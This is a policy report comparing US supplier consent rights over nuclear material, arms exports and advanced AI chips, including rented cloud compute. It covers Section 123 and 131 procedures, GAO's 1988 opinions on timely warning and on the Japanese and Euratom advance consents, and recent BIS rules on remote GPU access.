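# Supplier consent over nuclear material, arms and rented AI compute: retransfer clauses and chip re-export rules compared

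## What a supplier's consent right is

A supplier's consent right is a legal power to approve or refuse something a buyer later does with the goods. Governments keep such rights over a small class of exports that could do great harm in the wrong hands. The United States keeps them over nuclear fuel and reactors, weapons, and some goods with both civilian and military uses, including the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems.

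These rules developed around shipped goods, but customers can use computing power without any shipment. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, restated the requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Yet in November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tan (2026) discusses this case alongside several others in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech rented time on the chips over a network, and according to Tom's Hardware,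 lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal. The Chinese technology company Tencent did the same on a larger scale. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, contracts worth more than $1.2 billion gave Tencent, through a third party, the use of a significant portion of the 15,000 Blackwell processors of Datasection, a Japanese operator.

A company that needed US permission to buy a chip could use the same chip remotely without it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside its regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It narrowed the gap only with a rule on large-scale remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's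 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

### Neither a licence nor a promise

A licence for the first sale determines whether goods may leave the country. Refusing one is fairly easy, since the goods are still at home and the government is dealing with its own exporter. A consent right applies later, when the supplier has lost physical control of the goods and somebody else usually owns them. Nuclear trade uses separate documents for the two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues export licences, while an agreement between the two governments sets the lasting conditions. Such an agreement authorises trade but does not guarantee that any will happen (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, Congressional Research Service).

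Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act shows most clearly how a consent right differs from a bare promise, because it contains both. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine requirements for a nuclear cooperation agreement. Some are simple promises by the buyer, such as to keep the material physically secure or not to use anything it receives in a nuclear explosive or for any other military purpose. Others require the buyer to get US approval before it transfers the material to another country, reprocesses it or enriches it. The buyer may store separated plutonium only in a facility that the United States has approved in advance.

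A plain promise settles at signing what the buyer may do. If the supplier later objects, it has to show that the buyer broke the promise, and the two sides can argue for years over whether some piece of research was military. Under a consent right, the buyer breaches the agreement by going ahead without approval, even if the act is harmless. The supplier can also change its answer over time, refusing in one decade what it allowed in the last. That flexibility is valuable to the supplier but makes planning harder for the buyer, who may have to arrange a power station's fuel supply without knowing what the US government will permit in twenty years.

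### Three bodies of US law

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids significant civilian nuclear cooperation, such as the export of a reactor or its fuel, until the United States has a "123 agreement" with the other government. The State Department negotiates the agreement with the Energy Department's technical help and concurrence. Congress then has two review periods, totalling 90 days of continuous session, and can block an ordinary agreement by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. Once the agreement is in force, the Secretary of Energy handles later approvals, which the Act calls subsequent arrangements. The consent right therefore rests on an agreement between governments whose minimum terms Congress set in advance. A legal memorandum, Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022), calls the Act "perhaps unique among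 federal statutes" in this respect. The President can exempt an agreement from any of the Act's nine requirements on national security or nonproliferation grounds, but according to Kerr and Nikitin, every 123 agreement now in force was adopted without an exemption.

The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) governs weapons, and the State Department makes the decisions. Ambassador Tina Kaidanow's *Opening Statement to the Subcommittee on Terrorism, Nonproliferation and Trade* (2017) describes the two main ways foreign buyers obtain American arms. In a foreign military sale, the buying government contracts with the US Defense Department and signs a binding letter of offer and acceptance. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer deals with an American manufacturer, and the State Department licenses the export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In either case, a buyer that wants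 to pass the arms on needs the State Department's permission. For government sales, this requirement is part of the terms of sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the United States may not sell to a country that has not agreed to obtain the President's consent before a transfer. For commercial sales, the ITAR also impose the requirement by regulation.

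The basis for control is different for AI chips, which fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by BIS. BIS claims authority over "All U.S. origin items wherever located", as its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* puts it, and over some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or derive from American technology. It controls both re-export, which means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which means changing the item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS tells foreign companies in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers* (2015) that an American item stays under the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". Many such items can move without a licence, but where the regulations require one, BIS can refuse to allow a sale even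 between two companies that have never operated in the United States.

This works as a consent right, though the buyer may never have agreed to it. A reseller in Jakarta need not have signed anything with the US government, and its own government need not have agreed to the rule either. BIS can extend the rule quickly, by issuing a regulation instead of renegotiating with two dozen governments, but foreign governments have no obligations under it. Tan expects that extending it to cloud services would cause friction with the Southeast Asian countries that host the data centers and push some operators towards Chinese chips.

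### What happens in a reactor and in a data center

Fresh fuel for most power reactors is uranium. A few per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235, whose atoms split and release energy, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside the reactor, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then plutonium-239, mostly within days. After some years of operation, about one per cent of the fuel is plutonium. At that point the plutonium is hard to steal or use in a weapon because it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste in the fuel.

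Reprocessing takes away that protection. Workers behind heavy shielding chop up the used fuel rods, dissolve the fuel in acid and use solvents to draw off the uranium and plutonium. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in a bomb. Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* describes the terms the two countries settled in 2010, which allowed India to separate plutonium from the spent fuel of reactors containing American material. In such a case the buyer's reactor makes the plutonium, so the supplier never ships any. The buyer may extract it decades after the sale, in a plant the supplier did not help build.

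An operator that rents out AI compute fills a building with servers, each holding several AI chips, and links them with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The customer signs a contract, logs in over the internet and uploads a program and some data. The chips run the program, and the customer downloads the result. If the job was to train an AI model, the result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which the customer can copy and run on other machines anywhere. The chips stay in their racks throughout, in the operator's possession, and the operator can cut off the customer's access.

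For some purposes, a renter loses a great deal by not owning the chips. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need hardware on the spot. Rented chips are more than sufficient for training the most advanced models or analysing intelligence. Some of the deals also look rather like ownership, since Chinese customers have reserved much of the coming capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, which may be most of a chip's useful life. But unlike an owner, a renter cannot count on being able to move the hardware to China or keep using it after a political quarrel.

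### Five questions to ask of any consent right

The three bodies of law differ on too many points for a general comparison to be precise. This report therefore compares them on five questions, which apply to a cask of spent fuel as well as to a rented cluster of chips.

1. *What does the right attach to?* A 123 agreement covers nuclear material, reactors and certain secret data. The AECA covers weapons, but also training and other services, so a consent right can attach to something that nobody could put in a crate. BIS controls commodities, software and technology. With rented compute there are two candidates: the chip, which the EAR already cover wherever it goes, and the computing done on it, which BIS for years treated as outside them.

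2. *Which act triggers it?* Handing the goods to somebody else is the obvious trigger, and all three bodies of law have it. The nuclear rules go further and reach things the buyer does at home, with its own staff and its own fuel. Reprocessing is the main example. For arms, a new purpose can be a trigger too, and a country that receives American weapons as a gift must agree not to "permit any use" of them by outsiders without consent, under the U.S. Code's *Furnishing of defense articles or related training or other defense service*. That wording comes a good deal closer to describing a rental than a rule about shipments does.

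3. *Who decides, and by what test?* Before approving a subsequent arrangement, the Secretary of Energy must determine that it "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". With weapons, the President may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the new recipient. BIS judges applications under review policies that it can rewrite by regulation, and it did so for certain semiconductors in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A test in a statute binds an administration more tightly than one that the administration wrote for itself.

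4. *Does it reach what the goods produce?* Nuclear consent rights do. Congress extended them to material "produced through the use of" what the United States supplied, and without those words they would miss most of the plutonium that makes reprocessing dangerous. A trained AI model is the nearest counterpart on the computing side, but the likeness is loose. Fuel physically turns into plutonium, whereas a chip contributes no material to the model and is free the next morning to train another for a different customer.

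5. *How does the supplier see a breach, and what can it do about one?* Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep account of nuclear material in the buyer's country, and the United States must stop nuclear exports to a state that the President finds in material violation of its agreement, unless the President waives the cut-off. US officials check on exported arms through end-use monitoring, and an offending country can lose its eligibility for further sales. Under the EAR the penalties fall mainly on companies, as fines or as a ban on receiving American goods. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asian data centers, gives an idea of the detective work involved. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Commerce Department agents went with Singapore police to check its sites,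 according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). On such a visit an agent can count the chips in the racks. Finding out who has been logging in to them, and what for, takes the operator's records, and cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run.

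## Approval case by case: US control of reprocessing and plutonium transfers

According to the lawyer Eldon Greenberg in the Brookings memorandum, a foreign utility that wanted to send American-supplied fuel abroad for reprocessing before 1978 submitted a form called the MB-10, and US officials approved such requests "almost as a matter of course". A House committee found in 1977 that some of the agreements behind the form clearly gave the United States a veto over reprocessing, some clearly gave it none, and others required US officials to judge, without a set standard, whether a foreign plant was acceptable. The General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit agency was then called, reproduces the committee's complaint in *B-219816* (1988), a legal decision it wrote for Senator John Glenn.

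Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act and added Sections 127, 129 and 131. Glenn steered the bill through the Senate and later asked GAO whether the executive branch was obeying it.

### What the buyer guarantees

Three of the nine requirements in Section 123a, as given in the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*, establish the consent rights over retransfer, reprocessing and storage. The retransfer guarantee covers material, reactors and secret data, and it requires US consent for transfers abroad or to "unauthorized persons". It also covers plutonium made in a US-supplied reactor, even if the fuel came from elsewhere.

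Under the guarantee on reprocessing and enrichment, the buyer also needs US approval to alter the "form or content" of the more dangerous materials: plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 per cent, and anything that has been inside a reactor. A fuel factory can therefore press fresh low-enriched uranium into pellets without US approval, but it needs approval to do the same with plutonium.

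The storage guarantee applies even when nobody is doing anything with the material. It covers uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium.

Section 127 then repeats the main conditions for every export. Under the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, the NRC must check each licence application against six criteria, two of which require the buyer to get US approval before any retransfer and before any reprocessing. The United States may approve a retransfer only if the new recipient accepts the same conditions. The repetition is useful because agreements last for decades, and a buyer whose old agreement lacked a clear reprocessing veto would now have trouble getting fresh fuel. If the NRC finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order after a 60-day review in Congress, as Kerr and Nikitin explain.

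The retransfer criterion in Section 127 is also slightly narrower than the guarantee in Section 123a. It covers plutonium made from exported material but does not mention plutonium that an exported reactor makes from fuel from another source.

### How a request goes through Section 131

Sections 123a and 127 require the buyer to ask for approval. Section 131, titled *Subsequent arrangements* in the U.S. Code, sets out a four-stage procedure for answering these requests. Only the more sensitive ones go through all four stages.

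1. The Energy Department obtains the State Department's concurrence and consults the NRC and the Defense Department. If any of the four thinks that the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation, State must write an unclassified assessment, normally within 60 days, and Energy has to wait for it.
2. The Secretary of Energy makes a written finding that the arrangement will not harm the common defence and security. The department publishes the finding in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, together with notice of the arrangement. Nothing can take effect for 15 days after that.
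3. Some requests also require a report to the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate, giving the Secretary's reasons. These are requests to reprocess, to send material to a third country for reprocessing, or to move more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium. Another 15 days must pass, counted in days of continuous session. Weekends count and long adjournments do not. In an emergency the President can substitute 15 calendar days.
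4. A stricter test applies to reprocessing in any plant that had neither handled power-reactor fuel nor received a US approval to do so before 10 March 1978. It also applies when more than 500 grams of separated plutonium is going to a country without nuclear weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In making that judgement they must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion.

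For plants already operating in 1978, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. This weaker provision also mentions plutonium from those plants, so it overlaps awkwardly with the stricter one. In the 1980s disputes, GAO applied the stricter test to any plutonium shipment of more than 500 grams to a non-weapon state.

The 500-gram threshold is cautious. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, sixteen times as much, as the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Congress's own review is less strict. Section 131 gives it time to read the Secretary's report on a plutonium transfer but no special procedure for blocking the transfer, so members who object have to pass an ordinary law in about two weeks. Glenn still considered the waiting period important, and at his request the Senate changed it from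 calendar days to days in session.

### Twenty fuel assemblies from Spain

In August 1978, the Energy Department told the committees of a Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain, and the first approval under the new procedure followed. The Carter administration examined every such request separately. In a 1980 case involving Spain, for example, McGoldrick sent the other agencies the Energy Department's analysis and gave them twenty days to comment (*Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Involving Spain*, 1980).

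The utility Unión Eléctrica wanted to ship 20 used fuel assemblies from its José Cabrera reactor to Windscale, the British reprocessing site. The assemblies contained 5,126 kilograms of uranium and 29 kilograms of plutonium. Under the policy at the time, the Department of Energy would consider a request if the utility was running out of storage space and its country was working to expand storage. Otherwise, the reprocessing contract had to date from before April 1977, and approval had to serve a major nonproliferation aim.

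Energy Department officials calculated that the storage pool was 18 places short. Fuel and other items filled 41 of its 92 places, leaving 51, and the utility wanted to keep 69 free in case it had to empty the whole reactor in an emergency. But new racks would raise the capacity to 310 by the end of October, leaving 200 places beyond that reserve. The fuel was not due to leave until December, so lack of space did not justify the shipment.

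The contract was a better argument for approval. Unión Eléctrica had signed it in July 1969, when the US government considered reprocessing the proper way to deal with spent fuel, and the utility could hardly have foreseen the change of policy. Energy also thought an approval would help keep Spain's safeguards talks with the IAEA friendly. Spain had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had asked the agency to negotiate safeguards for its uninspected facilities.

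The British planned to reprocess the fuel in a plant they had not yet built, so the stricter test applied. Energy answered that the plutonium would stay in Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Spain had agreed not to direct the British to use the plutonium or send it anywhere without US approval. Energy recommended approving the shipment. The United States gave up rather little by approving the reprocessing, because it kept a separate right to refuse the plutonium's return to Spain.

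Case-by-case approval made it difficult for foreign buyers to run their power stations. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) records "considerable negative reaction from foreign nuclear trading nations" to the Act and related policies. Within a few years, the United States was granting some of those countries thirty-year approvals.

### Plutonium for Switzerland and Japan

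In the Spanish case, the United States had put off the harder decision of whether to let separated plutonium go to a country without nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration faced that decision twice in the mid-1980s and approved the transfer both times. GAO examined both approvals.

Switzerland had sent American-supplied fuel to France for reprocessing, with US permission. In August 1985 the United States approved sending the resulting plutonium from France to Germany, to be made into fuel, and then to Switzerland for experimental use in a power reactor. Neither Germany nor Switzerland had nuclear weapons. Japan made a similar request with fewer stages. France had reprocessed Japanese fuel of American origin, again with US permission, and Japan wanted the plutonium back for an experimental fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes.

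The Energy Department sent Congress a report on each of the two transfers, in much the same wording. It cited the countries' "non-proliferation credentials" and the need for US consent to any further use or transfer, and concluded that the risk of proliferation would not rise significantly. It also pointed to the countries' close relations with the United States, their IAEA membership and the physical security of the shipments. On timely warning, which it acknowledged was the foremost factor, the department wrote only that it believed the IAEA was applying effective safeguards where the plutonium would go.

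McGoldrick's analysis of the Spanish shipment has a nearly identical sentence about credentials and consent. In 1980 the wording referred to plutonium that would remain in a country with its own nuclear weapons. By 1985 the Energy Department was using it for plutonium going to countries that had none, the situation for which Congress had written the timely-warning test.

### The timely-warning formula

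Leonard Weiss, an aide to Glenn who worked on proliferation, set out what a proper test would involve. He distinguished four lengths of time, which GAO adopted as the framework for its own analysis:

- *Detection time* runs from the diversion of the material until the United States finds out. Safeguards may reveal the diversion afterwards, or intelligence may predict it beforehand.
- *Conversion time* is how long the country needs to turn the material into an explosive device.
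- *Warning time* is what remains between the discovery and the point at which the country could have a device.
- *Reaction time* is how long the United States needs to organise an effective diplomatic response.

The relation between them is simple:

warning time = conversion time − detection time

The warning is timely if warning time is greater than reaction time.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, converting plutonium oxide powder into metal bomb parts takes one to three weeks. Suppose inspectors discover a theft of the powder after 7 days, and Washington needs 30 days to put together an effective response. If conversion takes 21 days, the warning time is 21 − 7 = 14 days, less than half of what Washington needs. If conversion takes 7 days, there is no warning. The table makes the same two assumptions for other materials and counts a month as 30 days.

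| Material diverted | Conversion time | Warning time if detection takes 7 days | Timely if reaction takes 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | 0–3 days | No |
| Plutonium oxide, or plutonium mixed into fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | 0–14 days | No |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 1–3 months | 23–83 days | Only if conversion takes more than 37 days |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 83–353 days | Yes |

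Better inspections cannot provide enough warning for separated plutonium, because even instant detection would leave at most 21 days for the oxide. The House committee reached much the same conclusion in 1977, when it wrote that conventional reprocessing did not offer warning times of "more than a few days or weeks". It wanted officials to insist on roughly as much warning as they would get from spent fuel stored under inspection in a country that could not reprocess it.

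For these figures, the IAEA assumes that the country already has the workshops it needs, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. A country that had done none of this would take longer. The IAEA also leaves out the time needed to carry the material to the workshop and assemble the device. Its figure of 8 kilograms for a bomb is open to dispute too. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reprints estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a country with high technical skill could get a 20-kiloton explosion from 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, and one with low skill would need 6. A substantially smaller figure could also change the estimated conversion times.

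The formula also shows how the American test differs from the IAEA's goal of "timely detection". According to the Brookings memorandum, the agency aims to discover a diversion within the conversion time. An inspector who found the loss of oxide on day 20 of a 21-day conversion would have met that goal, but the United States would have only one day's warning. The Energy Department's remark about effective safeguards in Switzerland and Japan could therefore be true and still not answer the question in the Act.

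### Whether political factors count

By the time GAO took up the matter, the two sides agreed on more than was apparent from their letters. Both accepted that conversion time is a technical estimate and that reaction time is political, because it depends on what diplomacy can achieve and how fast. Their remaining disagreement was about detection time.

The Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate US agency, argued that with some countries the United States would learn of a diversion before it happened. American officials know a good deal about what goes on inside a friendly and open state, and intelligence might pick up the plan. In Weiss's formula, this makes detection time negative. If Washington learned of the plan 60 days in advance, the warning time for the plutonium oxide would be 21 + 60 = 81 days, and a transfer that had failed the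 test would pass comfortably. Weiss's definition allowed for such intelligence, but he and Glenn objected that officials seemed to be counting a country's general good character as intelligence. In the Swiss case, the agencies told GAO that they had considered Switzerland's "stable, democratic system", and in the Japanese case they added that Japan was a reliable ally.

The NRC sided with Glenn on the meaning of the test, though it agreed that neither approval would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. It thought timely warning was essentially technical and that political considerations belonged in the wider judgement about risk. Greenberg defends this reading by arguing that officials already weigh alliances and good behaviour when they judge the overall risk. If they also weighed them as part of timely warning, Congress would have had no reason to single out timely warning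 for "foremost consideration" in the Act.

The drafting history partly supports the executive branch. The House bill would have forbidden any approval without both "reliable detection" and timely warning, and the administration objected that this could rule out every form of reprocessing. Congress then dropped "reliable detection" and made timely warning the foremost factor in a broader judgement. It also stated that Section 131 was not meant to prohibit reprocessing permanently or unconditionally. According to a Senate report, officials could approve a request without timely warning if the other factors combined were strong enough to compensate.

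This last point seems to offer the more honest justification in cases like the Swiss one. Switzerland's stable democracy made a diversion unlikely, but it did not obviously help Washington learn of one sooner. Officials could have conceded that the warning would be too short, which would have disclosed the weakness to Congress, and argued that Switzerland was a safe recipient anyway.

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, answered on 28 January 1988 that officials could consider political factors when judging timely warning, but only where those factors changed the interval between the first indication of a diversion and the completion of a bomb. Officials still needed a technical estimate of how fast the particular country could convert the particular material into a bomb, given the material's form and quantity and the country's factories and experts.

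The two reports failed on that point because neither contained any sign of a conversion estimate, and GAO held that effective safeguards alone could not establish timely warning. The agencies replied that the Act did not require a separate determination on timely warning. GAO accepted this but concluded that officials still had to assess it, and that Congress had intended the reports to discuss it meaningfully. GAO could not tell from the reports alone whether Energy had made that assessment, so it did not find the Swiss and Japanese approvals unlawful. It noted that Energy had included a fuller analysis in a more recent report on reprocessing at Tokai-Mura in Japan.

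### Demanding the goods back and ending exports

If a buyer goes ahead without approval, the Act provides two main remedies, and neither fits the offence very well.

An agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must give the United States the right to demand the return of supplied material and equipment, along with any plutonium made with them. Section 123a requires this right to apply in only two cases, when the buyer sets off a nuclear explosive and when it ends or repudiates an agreement for IAEA safeguards. A buyer that reprocessed fuel without permission but kept IAEA safeguards in place would break its agreement without giving the United States this statutory ground for demanding the plutonium. A government that had just tested a bomb might also refuse to return its remaining material.

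The other remedy is to stop further nuclear exports under Section 129, titled *Conduct resulting in termination* in the U.S. Code. It covers more kinds of conduct. A state without nuclear weapons can lose American supplies if it sets off a nuclear explosion, ends or seriously violates IAEA safeguards, or fails to wind down weapons-related work. Any country, including one with nuclear weapons, can also lose American supplies if it materially violates its cooperation agreement or helps a non-weapon state work towards a bomb. Unauthorised reprocessing or retransfer would count as a material violation, which makes Section 129 the main sanction behind the consent rights. But it affects only future supplies, so it doesn't recover plutonium already separated, and it is a weaker threat to a buyer that can get its fuel from another country.

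The ban also depends on the President, who decides whether a violation has occurred and can waive the ban by determining that it would seriously harm US nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. A waiver takes effect only after it has been before Congress for 60 days of continuous session. Until 2008, the Act provided for Congress to block a waiver with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature, though a 1983 Supreme Court decision had put such vetoes in constitutional doubt. Congress now has to enact a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

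## Approval in advance: Japan, Euratom and India

President Reagan gave up the Carter administration's case-by-case review for some of the main US nuclear partners. In July 1981 he announced that the United States would not "inhibit or set back" civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, provided it posed no proliferation risk. Greenberg recounts in the Brookings memorandum that the State Department explained in June 1982 that it would, in certain cases, give a single approval for reprocessing that would last the life of a defined programme.

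With advance consent, the buyer still needs the supplier's permission but gets it at the start, for a whole class of future acts. Officials planned generous terms for Japan and for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which European Union countries run a common market in nuclear materials. Other partners would get approval only to send their spent fuel to Britain and France.

### Sweden, Norway and Finland

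Sweden and Norway came first, with agreements that took effect in April 1984, and Finland's went to Congress a year later. Each agreement contained the guarantees on retransfer and reprocessing that Section 123 requires. The advance approval was in the agreed minutes, a record of understandings that formed part of the agreement. For thirty years, Sweden could ship US-obligated spent fuel to La Hague in France or Sellafield (formerly Windscale) and have it reprocessed there. It had to keep records, notify the United States of each shipment and confirm that the US agreement with Euratom would cover the material while it was abroad.

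Sweden still needed American approval before it could bring the plutonium home, send it anywhere else or let anyone use it. Either government could also end the approval, wholly or in part, in exceptional circumstances, for example if it found that continuing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The terms were much like those in the Spanish case of 1980, but they covered thirty years of fuel instead of twenty assemblies.

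Senator Alan Cranston, two members of the House and six public interest groups sued to stop these consents. A federal court dismissed the case in 1985 as a political question that judges could not decide, and nobody appealed.

Senator Glenn put the same issue to the Comptroller General, who addressed it in the January 1988 opinion on timely warning. GAO found nothing in the Act that forbade putting an approval in the agreement itself. But such an approval had to satisfy Section 131 as well as Section 123, since officials could otherwise avoid the timely-warning test by choosing a different document. The Nordic consents passed because the reprocessing would take place in Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons, so the only added risk was that they would have more plutonium to guard.

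GAO accepted the agreements despite flaws in the paperwork. The Energy and State Departments had given Congress a conclusion on proliferation risk without an adequate analysis. GAO also found no sign that anyone had consulted the Defense Department, and no notice in the Federal Register. It warned that approvals for reprocessing in a country without nuclear weapons, or for returning plutonium to one, might not be legal.

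### What Japan could do without asking

The United States and Japan had already signed an agreement that did both. Its text appears in GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a second opinion the Comptroller General issued a month later for Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Article 5 allowed Japan to reprocess American-obligated material "if the parties agree". The two countries gave that consent in a separate implementing agreement, which went to Congress in the same package.

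The implementing agreement worked through four lists of facilities:

- *Annex 1* named the plants where Japan could have fuel reprocessed: Tokai-Mura in Japan, Sellafield and La Hague.
- *Annex 2* covered other Japanese sites that held separated plutonium, among them the experimental reactors Fugen and Joyo. Japan could store plutonium at these and at the Annex 1 plants.
- *Annex 3* listed the power reactors that could send spent fuel to the Annex 1 plants.
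- *Annex 4* was for facilities that Japan was still planning or building, including reprocessing plants and factories for plutonium fuel.

Japan could move a finished plant from Annex 4 to Annex 1 by sending the United States a letter. The letter had to describe the plant and confirm that Japan had settled inspection arrangements with the IAEA and would keep the site physically secure. The United States had 30 days to reply and could only acknowledge receipt. The consent therefore extended to plants that did not exist when Congress reviewed the agreement.

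American officials kept some influence over how new reprocessing plants would be inspected, but not over whether Japan should have them. Japan had to affirm that inspections would follow a "safeguards concept" the two governments had agreed on, or match those at a similar plant already in Annex 1. If the IAEA could not carry out the agreed concept, both governments had to make every effort to keep the plant's opening on schedule, and Japan could list the plant provisionally once both were satisfied with the interim safeguards.

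For each shipment of two kilograms or more of plutonium returning from Europe, Japan had only to give advance written notice and state that the transport met agreed security guidelines. Smaller shipments still needed separate consent, presumably because the negotiators preferred a few well-guarded voyages to many small ones. Under the ordinary Section 131 procedure, every shipment above 500 grams would have required a report to Congress and a waiting period. When GAO wrote its opinion, nobody had settled the route or designed the casks. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the Energy Department nevertheless approved the sea transport for thirty years, through a subsequent arrangement that took effect in October 1988.

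### When the United States can suspend Japan's consent

Either government may suspend all or part of its consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. It may do so only in exceptional cases. The text's examples are withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and serious breaches of that treaty, of IAEA safeguards or of the agreements with the United States.

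Before any suspension, the two governments must consult on the facts and on whether it is necessary. The decision must be made at the highest levels of government and only "in the most extreme circumstances", and the suspension must be as narrow and as short as the case allows. The suspending government must weigh the economic damage, keep the situation under review and lift the suspension as soon as it can. Until then, the two governments may go back to approving individual requests.

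The main agreement adds a stronger remedy. If Japan breaks the rules on storage, retransfer or reprocessing, the United States may, after consultation, end cooperation and demand its material back, paying fair market value. Section 123a requires a right of return in only two situations, so this right exceeds the statutory minimum. Japan has the same remedy against the United States. Article 11 obliges both governments to maintain their approvals on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis", and breaching it is among the grounds for termination. An American president who withdrew consent merely because US policy on plutonium had changed could put the United States in breach.

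### The dispute over legality

In its opinion of 29 February 1988, GAO concluded that the Japanese agreement failed both parts of the Act. Under Section 123, Congress had wanted approval rights that were "unqualified" and set out "unambiguously". GAO found that the agreement did not provide them, because it reserved the right in one document and exercised it in full in another. The objection under Section 131 was that officials had applied the timely-warning test once, for thirty years, when no one could say with confidence what Japan's technical skills, the quality of inspections or relations between the two countries would be in 2018.

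GAO quoted the executive branch's answers in order to rebut them. Because the consent covered only activities that "meet and continue to meet" the criteria in US law, State Department officials saw no real difference between promising to approve reprocessing on certain conditions and approving it for as long as those conditions held. They also thought Congress had gained from the change, because it could review a new agreement for up to 90 days but a subsequent arrangement for only 15.

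GAO replied that Congress would get its 90 days once in thirty years, instead of 15 days for every request. On the larger point, the State Department overlooked who has to act when something goes wrong. If the United States has only promised to approve reprocessing, Japan must ask and wait for an answer, so doubt or delay in Washington stops the work. If it has already approved, the plants keep running until an American president decides to confront an ally, even though the written conditions may be identical.

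The executive branch had a better case on timely warning than it had for the Swiss and Japanese transfers of 1985, when it offered Congress hardly any analysis. This time the two departments examined Japan's industry, laboratories and stocks of material in about eighteen pages. They conceded that Japan had enough plutonium or other weapon-usable material for a bomb and much of the necessary technology. But they said Japan would have to reassign key scientists and obtain special equipment from abroad, and they expected American officials to notice. In 1988 GAO accepted these facts about Japan's position but objected that they might change.

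GAO's argument on Section 123 is less convincing. A month earlier, it had accepted the Nordic agreements, which had the same structure, with a guarantee in the main text and an attached approval. GAO said those agreements were different because their approval was limited and left later decisions to the United States. That is a good reason to prefer the Nordic agreements, but it makes the legality of advance consent depend on its breadth, which the Act does not limit.

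Greenberg would have ruled out all such consents. He points out that before 1978 the law allowed retransfers "as specified in the agreement" and that Congress deleted those words. He also relies on Section 131, under which officials compare the risk of proliferation with the risk "at the time that approval is requested". If approval were requested only once, in 1987, officials would use the 1987 risk as the baseline for the whole life of the agreement. He sees no difference between an agreement that permits reprocessing outright and one that never required approval.

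Majorities of both foreign affairs committees had already objected to the agreement in December 1987. They asked Reagan either to renegotiate it or to resubmit it as an exemption from the Act, which would have required a vote of approval in Congress. The NRC and the Secretary of Defense also opposed the agreement. Reagan kept to the ordinary procedure, which requires no such vote, and GAO acknowledged that only new legislation could stop him. In March 1988 the Senate rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement came into force that July.

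### Euratom as a single territory

European countries obtained still broader terms in 1995. Under Article 8 of Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), they may reprocess American-obligated fuel at any plant on a list that Euratom keeps. As in the Japanese agreement, Euratom can add a plant by letter and the United States can only acknowledge receipt. Unlike the Japanese text, Article 8 does not make reprocessing conditional on agreement between the parties. Greenberg writes that the negotiators "abandoned all pretense of statutory compliance".

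He is right about reprocessing, but the United States kept more control over retransfers out of Euratom. The two sides exchange lists of approved countries, and low-enriched uranium and reactor equipment may go to a listed country without a separate request. A country needs its own 123 agreement with the United States to get on the American list. A further list with stricter criteria covers spent fuel and plutonium, and any other transfer needs case-by-case approval. The United States can add a country at any time but must consult Euratom before removing one, and may not do so to gain a commercial advantage.

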